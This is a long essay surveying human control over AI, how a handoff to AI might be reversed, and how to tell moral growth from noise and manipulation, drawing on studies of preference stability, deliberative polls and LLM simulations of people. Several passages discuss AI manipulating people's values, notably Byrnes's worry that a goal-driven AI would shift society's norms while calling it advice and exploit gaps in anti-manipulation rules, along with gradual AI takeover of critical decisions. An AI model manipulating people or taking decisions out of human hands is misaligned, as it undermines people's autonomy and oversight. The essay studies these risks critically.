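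An AI would also have to work out whether moral facts exist, a question Bentham's Bulldog would put to it once people were confident in its philosophical reasoning. If it wrongly concluded that they do, it might override nearly everyone's values for the sake of facts that don't exist. His argument is therefore much stronger for moral realists, and even they would first need a reliable way to test the AI.

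### A handoff that people could take back

If humans hand control to AI early, Bentham's Bulldog would want a legal process for taking it back, something like a constitutional convention. He also asks why it should be safer to leave power with humans, who might later give it to AI, than to give it to AI, which might give it back. One answer is that people can hand over power whenever they like, but may be unable to recover it from something much more intelligent.

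A post called *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes a more limited version. The AI systems would pursue minimal goals by conservative means, and postpone projects such as expanding into space until they understood human values better. They would interview actual people about those values instead of simulating people or reasoning from brain scans. According to the post, people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions in the meantime, because there is a good enough chance that AI would eventually hand decisions back.

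This combines handoff with re-elicitation and avoids much of what makes a permanent handoff frightening. But a commenter on the post warns that people might lose the ability to govern without noticing. Reviewing an AI's proposals is different from producing a plan and carrying it out under pressure. After twenty years, a parliament might still meet every week and ask sensible questions, even though none of its members had ever had to run anything.

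### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders argued publicly about handoff in late November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions, though society would need time to adapt. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

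Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

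Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security was worth giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

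Observers disagreed about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. A month earlier, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

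Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but tasks often contain moral decisions. An AI that ran a drug trial by itself would have to decide how much risk the volunteers should take, unless a human made that decision. Bentham's Bulldog thinks handoff could happen gradually, as AI makes more and more of the critical decisions. Leaders who reject handoff could still cause it this way, and Mowshowitz thinks none of the AI companies has a workable plan to prevent it.

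## Telling moral growth from noise and manipulation

If people keep the moral decisions for themselves, an AI that serves them has to keep asking what they think, and eventually someone's answer will change. Before updating the AI, its designers need to know whether that person's values have changed and, if so, what changed them. Some answers change for no good reason, and researchers can at least measure how often. Keswani and colleagues measured this in unusual detail in their study of who should get a scarce kidney.

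### How much answers change by themselves

Each pair showed two hypothetical patients, each described by eight facts, including years on the waiting list, dependent children, drinking, violent crimes, and the years of life a transplant would add. A session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. The six repeated pairs came back twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients sometimes switched to opposite sides, so that people would not recognize them.

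The researchers analyzed answers from only 404 of the 1,410 people who took part, so those 404 were probably more conscientious than most. Only 132 completed all five sessions, and they took just eight days or so on average.

Response stability, one of the researchers' two measures of consistency, is how often someone gives their usual answer to a repeated pair. A woman who finishes five sessions sees each of these pairs ten times, so if she chooses patient A eight times, her response stability for that pair is 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5. The 6 to 20 percent of answers that changed in this study are those that differed from the participant's usual answer.

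Model stability is about whether someone seems to be deciding in the same way. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the person's 60 answers, which estimated how much weight they gave each fact. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs, and calculated:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

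If the two models agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, the score is (0.85 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.7. A score of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

The researchers split participants at the median on each measure, so "stable" here means stable relative to the other participants. By that standard, 147 people were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Another 55 answered the repeated pairs inconsistently but kept weighing the facts in much the same way, while 49 answered the repeated pairs consistently but their way of deciding shifted. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). People were less consistent when they found a pair difficult or took more facts into account, and perhaps also when they thought for longer, so inconsistency can be a sign that someone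 is taking a hard decision seriously.

Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate AI model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, though that model was less accurate for everyone. For the least stable people, predictions tended to get worse as the training data got older.

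### What two weeks can show

These results give designers a rough noise floor, meaning the amount of change to expect when nothing has happened. It is higher than the 6 to 20 percent suggests, because when an AI compares two answers, either of them could be the unusual one. If someone gives her usual answer 90 percent of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, the chance that two answers differ is:

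2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If an AI asks her 50 such questions this year and again next year, about nine answers will differ even if her values haven't changed, and anything from four to fourteen would be normal. An AI that updated after every different answer would mostly be following noise. Designers can address this fairly easily by asking each question several times, as Keswani and colleagues did, and looking for changes that last.

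But two weeks of questions about imaginary patients can't show much about moral growth. The researchers didn't give participants new arguments or introduce them to anyone on dialysis. Some participants came to weigh fewer facts, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to boredom or insight. A designer should ignore the later answers if they came from boredom and prefer them if they came from insight. It would help to know how often people contradicted themselves within a single session, since few people's values change in twenty minutes, but the researchers don't report this separately.

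Participants' own accounts of how they had made their decisions, given at the end of the fifth session, didn't settle the matter either. On one measure, the people with the steadiest answers described their decisions least accurately, apparently because they claimed to consider more facts than they used. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and need to collect people's reasons as well.

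Designers also need to know what kind of preference an answer expresses. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, which hunger or a shortage of money can easily shift, from practical goals, from commitments that form part of someone's identity, and from abstract values, which tend to last. If a woman says she cares less about charity in the week her rent is due, her values may not have changed.

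### What makes a change legitimate

Repeating the questions removes much of the noise, but it doesn't separate growth from manipulation, because the effects of both can last for years. In *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann calls on AI designers to protect legitimate value changes and avoid causing illegitimate ones. To tell them apart, she suggests looking at how much the person determined the process, including whether they directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

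Ammann's examples are about people who come to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears what his friend hears. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A third person gets hooked on jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps showing them, largely because this makes money for the platform. Ammann thinks the first change is legitimate, the second is not, and the third is ambiguous. All three people end up loving jazz, so she must be judging something other than the result.

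She offers this test as a starting point, and it needs additions. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies deliberately shape some preferences, for example when schools teach fairness or health services discourage smoking. Children don't choose to go to school, but few people would call everything they learn there illegitimate. The man who laughed at jokes about his colleague's stammer didn't set out to change his views either, but he could have ended the conversation, and that may matter more than whether he chose to start it.

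Ammann's concern about blocking legitimate change partly follows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they need room to change their minds. She thinks an AI could take away that room without forbidding anything. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen to argue that people who turn their values into explicit measures gradually stop noticing whatever the measures leave out. For example, a recruiter who reads an odd application may realize that the company needs someone it hadn't thought of looking for. An AI that screens applications by the company's existing criteria will reject that person, and the company won't learn that it needed them.

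An AI's influence on people's lives is a serious problem for re-elicitation. If an AI arranges a woman's life around last year's answers, she may give the same answers this year because she has met nothing that could change them. Designers would be wrong to conclude from her answers that her values are stable.

Ammann's standard also has a drawback. It would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody could direct the change or back out of it. She accepts this because she thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

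### One conversion and several tests

Religious conversion is a hard case because people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was growth. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Brenda, an atheist who visits the Vatican for the art. Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her deeply. She goes back to it every day, and by the end of the trip she believes in God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Suppose she also tells her AI to leave her savings to the Church instead of the humanist charity she has supported for thirty years.

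Brenda's conversion does fairly well on Ammann's test. Nobody pressured her, and she could have stopped going back. But she wasn't looking for God, and she didn't choose to be so moved. A more sudden conversion, like Saint Paul's on the road to Damascus, would do badly, although many Christians regard it as a model of moral growth.

Another test is whether the earlier self would endorse the change. Brenda fails because, as an atheist, she would have been dismayed by it. Many slaveholders who became abolitionists would fail too. If the later self's endorsement is enough, Brenda passes, but so does anyone whom a cult has thoroughly indoctrinated. Requiring both selves to agree is the most cautious option, but it allows little except growth people already wanted. Giang, in Pettigrew's example, would pass. He values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more about frivolity,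 and he could come to do so by spending time with a more playful friend.

An AI could instead ask the earlier self which ways of changing her mind she would trust. *Legitimate Deliberation* develops this idea from a principle in probability theory that people should generally trust their own future opinions. Exceptions include opinions they form while drunk, exhausted or dreaming. The essay proposes that an AI should likewise give no weight to feedback it obtained by manipulating people. Before her trip, Brenda might have said that she would trust a conclusion she reached by reading theology, but not one she reached while overwhelmed by a sculpture. But people can also learn from strong emotion, as the man who nursed his mother did. To answer well, the earlier self must already know which experiences lead to insight, and she may be wrong about that too.

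Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves and has the present one choose for them all, using a weighted average of their values. He doesn't try to decide which self is right. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he argues that people should give their future selves some weight because those selves will live with the results. They may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. He leaves the exact weights open.

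Brenda has almost no future left, but she was an atheist for thirty years, and if her past selves went without things to build up her savings, she may owe them part of the money. Splitting it between the Church and the charity seems a decent compromise. That split doesn't tell us whether she has grown morally, which isn't a question Pettigrew is trying to answer. An AI that used only his weights would be easy to exploit, because anyone who manipulated a person into having new values would give those values weight in its decisions.

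Pettigrew also discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who feels drawn to call a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed, and that terror is interfering with how they normally guide his choices. Brenda, on the other hand, converted when she believed she had many years to live. An AI given only their final requests couldn't tell the two cases apart. If it also had a record of when their views changed and what was happening at the time, it would have a reasonable chance of doing so.

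### Counsel and manipulation

Such a record is less helpful when the AI influenced the person. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, looked for a way to distinguish counsel, which changes people's goals in a good way, from manipulation, which changes them in a bad way. He wanted a definition precise enough to build into the motives of a future AI, and he now suspects that no useful one exists.

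Byrnes begins with the fact that people's long-term goals are unsettled and easy to influence, so an AI can't simply check whether it is respecting them. He then tries to explain how people ordinarily recognize manipulation. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, most people would trace the act to Bob's will rather than yours. But this way of thinking treats a person's will as uncaused, when everything people want has causes, including what others tell them. An AI that understood you extremely well could predict the effects of honest advice as easily as those of brainwashing, and the idea of an uncaused will wouldn't help it tell them apart. Byrnes adds that people often choose the word according to whether they approve, and tend to say that a leader they admire "inspires" people while one they dislike "manipulates" them.

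One of several replacements he considers is to penalize the AI for any difference between what someone wants after talking to it and what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. A researcher who has proposed this as a stopgap says it would let the AI tell you that a store is closed, but not tell you moving stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much you care about pigs. The rule would prevent much manipulation, but it would also prevent much moral growth, which is the harm Ammann warns about.

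Another option is to compare the person's new views with the ones they would reach after unlimited reflection, but this brings back all the difficulties of extrapolated volition. Or designers could build an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes finds this more attractive, but he wants AI to explain important and unfamiliar truths, and he doubts that it could do this well without caring whether people understand them. People's beliefs also affect what they want. He fears that an AI with a strong goal of its own and a sincere wish not to manipulate anyone would slowly shift society's norms toward that goal, and regard everything it did as helpful advice.

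Byrnes makes a good case that nobody has the definition of manipulation he wants, but people might manage without one. One reader replied that people can judge for themselves, by telling the AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. Another objected that an AI with its own aims would look for ways to influence people that they would have rejected beforehand but wouldn't recognize as manipulation at the time. Both seem right, but about different systems. The instruction could work well for an AI with no stake in the answer, but an AI that badly wants a particular answer would exploit any gap in the instruction.

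A third reader suggested that the AI should try to get people to understand the evidence fully without trying to influence their conclusions. This partly answers Byrnes's worry about teaching, since a teacher can check whether a student can explain an argument without checking whether she agrees with it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly contrasts rhetoric, which is used to convince an audience for some purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry, which can change people's views and leave their autonomy intact. The contrast is useful, but Socrates asked some leading questions, and an AI would still have to choose which evidence to present first.

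Researchers who study real conversations have to rely on working rules. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives instructions for judging whether a chatbot distorted someone's values. They exclude cases where the chatbot helped the user put existing values into words, where it corrected a factual mistake and the user's values adjusted naturally, and where the change was "genuine learning." These rules are sensible for the easier cases, but recognizing genuine learning is the original problem. The instructions also cover only a single interaction, so they would miss the slow shift in norms that worries Byrnes.

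### Asking which value is wiser

Researchers can avoid having to define manipulation by asking people to recognize moral growth when they see it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested one way to do this, moral graph elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They objected that averaging people's values ignores what people learn as their values change, and would capture "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

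Five hundred Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics, each picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. An interviewer built on GPT-4, then a leading language model, asked what a good answer should take into account. If someone replied with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to. It then summarized the value behind those choices on a card, which the participant could edit. About 97 percent of participants ended up with a card.

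Next, participants compared values. One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. For example, participants thought it was wiser to help someone put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

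The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which ranks a value higher when arrows reach it from other highly ranked values. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among people who had had or considered an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more participants' judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers took this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. The result is encouraging, but it is only one example.

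About 89 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants. These figures are better evidence that participants would accept the method than that it identifies wisdom, because people may also feel well represented by a flattering summary.

The stories are a bigger weakness. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one so that the change seemed like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledged that a convincing story might sway people. A skilled writer could probably make the man in the online group sound as if he had grown when he turned against his neighbors. A simple check would be to write the same stories in reverse and see whether participants approved of those changes too. This check would be even more important now because today's models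 are much more capable than GPT-4.

The experiment also didn't follow anyone over time, so the arrows show which changes people approve of in stories, and real changes may be quite different. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published these results, but they were working on one with a larger graph. A later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), proposes aligning institutions as well as AI systems, using what it calls "thick models of value".

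The most useful part for re-elicitation may be that an AI could ask someone whose answer has changed what she used to pay attention to, what she pays attention to now, and whether the new value takes care of what mattered in the old one. The man who stopped laughing at his colleague could easily answer that he still wants to get along with people at work, and that this now includes the colleague.

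Brenda's case would be harder, because a majority in a mostly Christian country might judge that she had become wiser, while a majority in a mostly secular one might judge that she had not. When people can't find a value that satisfies both sides of a question, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest voting or giving people separate, personalized models. A personalized model would have shared Brenda's atheism before the trip and her faith after it, just as an AI that simply recorded her latest answer would have.

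## Whether deliberation improves moral views, and whether simulation can predict it

Brenda's views began to change while she was looking at a sculpture, without anyone arguing with her. Extrapolated volition and the long reflection rely on a more orderly process, in which people learn more, talk things over and arrive at better moral views. Most people would say this has happened at least once, when Britain turned against slavery. In 1700 hardly anyone there thought slavery was wrong. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

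The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied what drove this change. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she asks how anyone can know that it was moral learning without assuming that today's beliefs are right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers that we can look at how the change happened. If a society changed its norms because people discovered something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. People can discover such things by reducing their biases or by trying out new social arrangements, which she calls experiments in living.

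### What changed people's minds about slavery

Abolitionists had good arguments, but the arguments alone seem to have achieved little. Anderson (2015) concludes from the American case that traditional moral arguments, including the Golden Rule, were mostly ineffective against biases rooted in racism and inequality. For example, a slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule but claim that it only required him to be a kind master, since that is what he would want if he were a slave.

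Testimony was harder to answer. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, published his life story in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it. His example disproved some readers' belief that Africans were content in slavery or fit for nothing else.

Anderson also gives great weight to contention, in which people press their claims on others by anything from petitions to revolt. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against slavery, and many families stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose up at the end of 1831, burning plantations, and Parliament voted for abolition less than two years later. Revolts frightened the government, but they probably changed some minds too, because they made it difficult to keep believing that enslaved people were happy.

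Abolition was also a practical experiment. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried different forms of free labor, and how freed people's disputes over the terms shaped the general understanding of freedom. In Jamaica, sugar production fell sharply, partly because many freed people preferred to grow food on their own land. Planters saw this as a failure, but for the freed people, not having to cut cane for a planter was much of the point of freedom. Even a perfect forecast of the sugar harvest would not have settled whether the experiment had worked, because people had to argue about what it was for.

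Philip Kitcher thinks people make moral progress by solving problems, especially the problem that some people's complaints go unheard. His ideal is a well-informed conversation in which everyone affected takes part and tries to see the others' side. Buchanan and Powell focus more on the conditions that make people willing to listen. They argue that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel safe, and withdraw it when they feel threatened by disease, war or competition. If they are right, the outcome of the same conversation could depend on how safe people feel when they have it.

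Suppose an AI in 1780 had tried to compute where British opinion on slavery would end up. It could have found the arguments fairly easily, since Quakers had already published many of them. But it would also have needed to know what enslaved people would say once they could publish, when they would revolt, how Parliament would react, and what freed people would do with their freedom. The podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Examining Ethics, 2018) summarizes Anderson's finding that answering the question of slavery took many years, many kinds of people, and action as well as talk. On this account, an AI that simulated only a debate would leave out much of what changed people's views. So would a long reflection that consisted mostly of discussion, though MacAskill's version, with its many cultures and free migration, leaves plenty of room for experiments in living.

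### Reasons to doubt that it was learning

The historian Christopher Brown thinks abolition could easily not have happened. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he points out that people in many civilizations questioned slavery and that slaves often fought it, but that nobody built a lasting, successful moral campaign against it until the British did in the 1700s. If reflection naturally led people to oppose slavery, we would expect several such campaigns to have arisen independently.

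Brown's argument doesn't show that abolition was not progress, since a discovery can be real even if it happened only once. The argument is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to compute moral progress by simulation. An AI that simulated the future many times from 1700 might have found abolition in only a few runs. Under Yudkowsky's rules, it would then have left the question open.

Others think the cause was money. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, one character explains that rich men stopped wearing ornate clothes once the middle class could afford them, because the clothes no longer showed that the wearer was rich. Another character suggests that morals have also changed as a side effect of increasing wealth, an idea Hanson had put forward in reply to Huemer. Even if wealth caused the change, it could still be just as much of an improvement,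 because people who no longer profit from an injustice have less reason to deceive themselves about it. But an AI would then have to predict economic growth to predict moral growth.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, the computer scientist Wei Dai says he thinks the vast majority of people don't care about working out what is right through careful philosophy, and "instead are playing status games with other focal points". His essay *Morality is Scary* attributes much moral change to this competition for status. People adopt the views that earn respect in their group, and their morals change when the group starts to admire something else. Brown's book *Moral Capital* gives this some support, since it argues that opposing the slave trade became a way to gain moral prestige after Britain lost its American colonies.

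Competing for status can also lead people toward the truth. Physics improves because scientists compete for prestige, and it usually goes to those whose predictions turn out to be correct. Moral reformers rarely face such a clear test, although Anderson's experiments in living may sometimes provide one. Without a test, a group can come to admire cruelty as easily as kindness. Dai concludes that the priority for now should be to preserve humanity's ability to do the best thing eventually, which is close to the view of people who want to keep options open.

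Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, write that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". Most of their paper is about a deeper worry, that evolution may have given us values we have no reason to trust. If you learned that someone had once given you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia, you should stop relying on that belief, even though it might be true. Some philosophers argue that our values are similar, because evolution favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was right. If they are right, thinking for longer may not help, because people's reflection starts from those values.

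Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are extremely controversial, and they consider the versions that target all moral values the least plausible. A narrower version might target only the tendency to favor one's own group or species, and people could use it to correct that bias, much as Anderson recommends. But Dale and Saad warn that an AI that learned to distrust tribal feelings might also discard the idea that friends and family matter especially. Anyone who simulated reflection would need a rule for where to stop such corrections.

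### What a weekend of deliberation does

Political scientists can run small deliberations with a control group. In a deliberative poll, they survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the issues, and then ask the same questions again. In the best-known recent example, America in One Room, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. They read balanced briefings, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part.

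Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, asked people for their views on 47 policy proposals before and after a weekend of deliberation. On 26 of these, large numbers of Democrats and Republicans started at opposite extremes, and on 20 of the 26 the parties moved significantly closer together. Some of the changes were large. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and the share who supported letting people brought to the country illegally as children stay rose from 36 to 61 percent. The control group's views hardly changed.

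The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 polarized questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). These are the participants' averages:

| Issue | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
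| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

On immigration, where the average had moved the most, more than two thirds of the change had disappeared. Only the small change on health care seemed to last, but a comparison with the control group appeared to show no long-term effects on policy views.

Other effects lasted longer. In October 2020, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent in the control group. The control group was slightly more conservative from the start, which explains some of this gap. But a model that allowed for people's starting views still underestimated support for Biden among participants in the political middle. Participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions were worth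 listening to. Fishkin and colleagues believe the weekend made them more engaged citizens, even though most of their new policy views faded.

It is hard to say which of the participants' answers an AI should have used. An AI that asked them on the Sunday afternoon would have adopted a much more generous immigration policy than one that asked the following July. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a government consulting the public should prefer the Sunday answers, because people gave them when the arguments were fresh. By July, the participants had lived through months of a bitter election campaign. Designers who counted only lasting changes of opinion, in order to filter out noise, would have ignored the answers people had thought about most carefully.

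### Policies, facts and values

A Republican who changed his mind about refugees may have learned that they commit fewer crimes than he thought, or he may have come to care more about them. Only the second is clearly a change in his moral views, and we can't tell from his answer to the policy question which one happened.

Fairly few of the survey's questions were about values themselves. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, sorted 72 of the questions by subject and counted 47 about policies, 9 about facts and 7 about abstract values. Another 5 were about people who disagreed with the participant, such as whether they were thinking clearly, and 4 were about political self-confidence. On the questions about opponents, participants became less hostile by an average of 0.21 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Judging opponents more fairly is arguably a kind of moral growth, though the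 change was small. In an earlier deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics came to see each other as more trustworthy and more open to reason.

Some evidence suggests that facts were not the whole explanation. According to Fishkin and colleagues, when researchers have tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. That suggests discussion matters, but perhaps only because people take in facts better when they have to discuss them. Researchers could find out more by asking the Republican whether he would still want to admit more refugees if the crime figures were as bad as he used to think. If he said yes, his values had probably changed.

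Averages can also hide changes in individual views, since two people who swap positions leave the average unchanged. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzes three large deliberative polls and finds that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all moving in the same direction. A model that simulates reflection could therefore predict the average perfectly and still be wrong about nearly everyone.

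Good discussion can change people's policy views a great deal, at least for a while, and make them a little fairer to their opponents. These polls offer much weaker evidence that discussion improves people's values, and no evidence about what centuries of discussion would do.

### How well models imitate particular people

Leike's simulated assemblies would need a model that can answer as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and opinions, and the participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then gave a language model this material, without the answers it had to predict, and asked it 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American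 attitudes.

In the latest version of the study, which uses a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, the predictions matched people's real answers 72.8 percent of the time. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. Researchers often report the ratio of these two figures:

72.8 / 79.5 ≈ 92 percent

The study's original headline figure, which *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still quotes, was 85 percent. Ratios like this make the models look more accurate than they are, because always guessing the most common answer would be right 59.3 percent of the time and score 75 percent on the same measure. Still, the model clearly learned a lot about individuals. When given only basic facts such as their age, race and politics, it was right 60.4 percent of the time, hardly better than that baseline.

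The model did worse at predicting how people treat each other when money is at stake. Participants played five games in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Even with the interviews and surveys, the model's predictions were no closer than assuming everyone would make the average choice. What people say about themselves may not reveal much about how generous they will be.

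The simulated people also reacted too strongly. In five experiments, including one on how people assign blame, researchers showed different groups different material. The typical effect was about five times as large among the simulated people as among the real ones. A second project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the project's simulations were nearly as accurate as Park's at predicting individual answers, but reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects the researchers checked. This suggests that simulations predict what people already think better than how they will respond to something new.

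### Whether models can predict a change of mind

Simulated reflection depends on predicting how people's views would change. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts in football. The participants read three online comments on each topic and then gave their views again. The researchers asked six language models to predict each person's second answer from their first answer, their personality and background, and the comments they had read.

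Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias. But their simulated people changed their minds more often than real people did, and by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of how convincing each person would find the comments were also essentially unrelated to the participants' own rankings. When the models had to guess people's first answers too, all six failed. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up over many rounds, because each round would start from opinions already less like those of real people. This is worrying for the chain of delegates, which could involve thousands of rounds.

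A model can get the average change exactly right and still be useless for predicting individuals. Suppose 80 out of 100 people keep their opinion and 20 move by two points. The average change is 0.4. If a model predicts that everyone will move by 0.4, its average error is:

(80 × 0.4 + 20 × 1.6) / 100 = 0.64

Predicting that nobody will change gives a smaller average error, 0.4, because it is exactly right about 80 people. A model of moral growth should at least be more accurate than that prediction.

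Wali and Tayyab used America in One Room to test five somewhat older models. They described its participants to the models by 13 characteristics, such as party, age and income, and asked for their answers before and after reading briefings. None of the models reproduced the participants' small drop in hostility toward opponents. Three exaggerated it by a factor of five to seven, DeepSeek V3's simulated people barely changed, and GPT-5.1's became more hostile. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated people from both models they tested this way still became friendlier to their opponents, by 0.75 points, so something other than the arguments was changing their answers.

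These models read the briefings but mostly didn't take part in a discussion, so the comparison is not quite fair. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a full deliberation and used newer models. It simulated a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57 percent at first, 59.3 percent after they studied the issue, and 59.2 percent after three days of discussion. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real survey records and had them debate in groups of six. With each of the six models tested, a majority ended up against the reactors. All six models gave the real outcome correctly when asked directly, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the result.

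In similar simulated debates on other Korean policies, the participants answered each other, gave reasons for both sides and often changed their minds. But they changed their minds about as much when they couldn't see what anyone else had written. Between 81 and 93 percent also switched sides when the researchers showed them an opposing argument and told them it was their own. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to find arguments for real people to consider, which is much closer to Carlsmith's modest use of simulation than to Leike's assemblies.

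These failures may be due as much to thin descriptions of people as to the models. Each simulated Korean was described by only five characteristics, while Park and colleagues used two hours of interviews with each person. Better descriptions reduced many of the errors in that study, and they might also help models predict how views change.

### A test of predicted moral growth

No published study seems to have tested whether a model can predict how particular people's moral views will change after serious deliberation. *DEBATE* (2025) records real people's opinions before and after they talk to each other, which is part of what such a test needs, but the conversations last less than half an hour. Jang and colleagues couldn't track individuals because the organizers of the Korean poll never released participants' later answers.

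A direct test would start with long interviews of perhaps a thousand people. Researchers would ask them several times about moral questions, such as how much the suffering of farm animals matters, to measure how often their answers change for no reason. They would ask about relevant facts separately. A model would then predict how each person would answer after deliberating, and the researchers would seal the predictions. Half the people, chosen at random, would spend several months discussing the questions, visiting farms and meeting the people who work there. The other half would carry on as usual. Everyone would answer again at the end, a year later and five years later.

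The model would have to predict who changed, in which direction and for what reasons, and do better than a forecast that nobody would change. Its predictions should also fail when researchers replace the real arguments with unrelated articles, such as ones about pasta. Passing these tests would show only that the model could predict a few years of moral change, not whether the changes were improvements.

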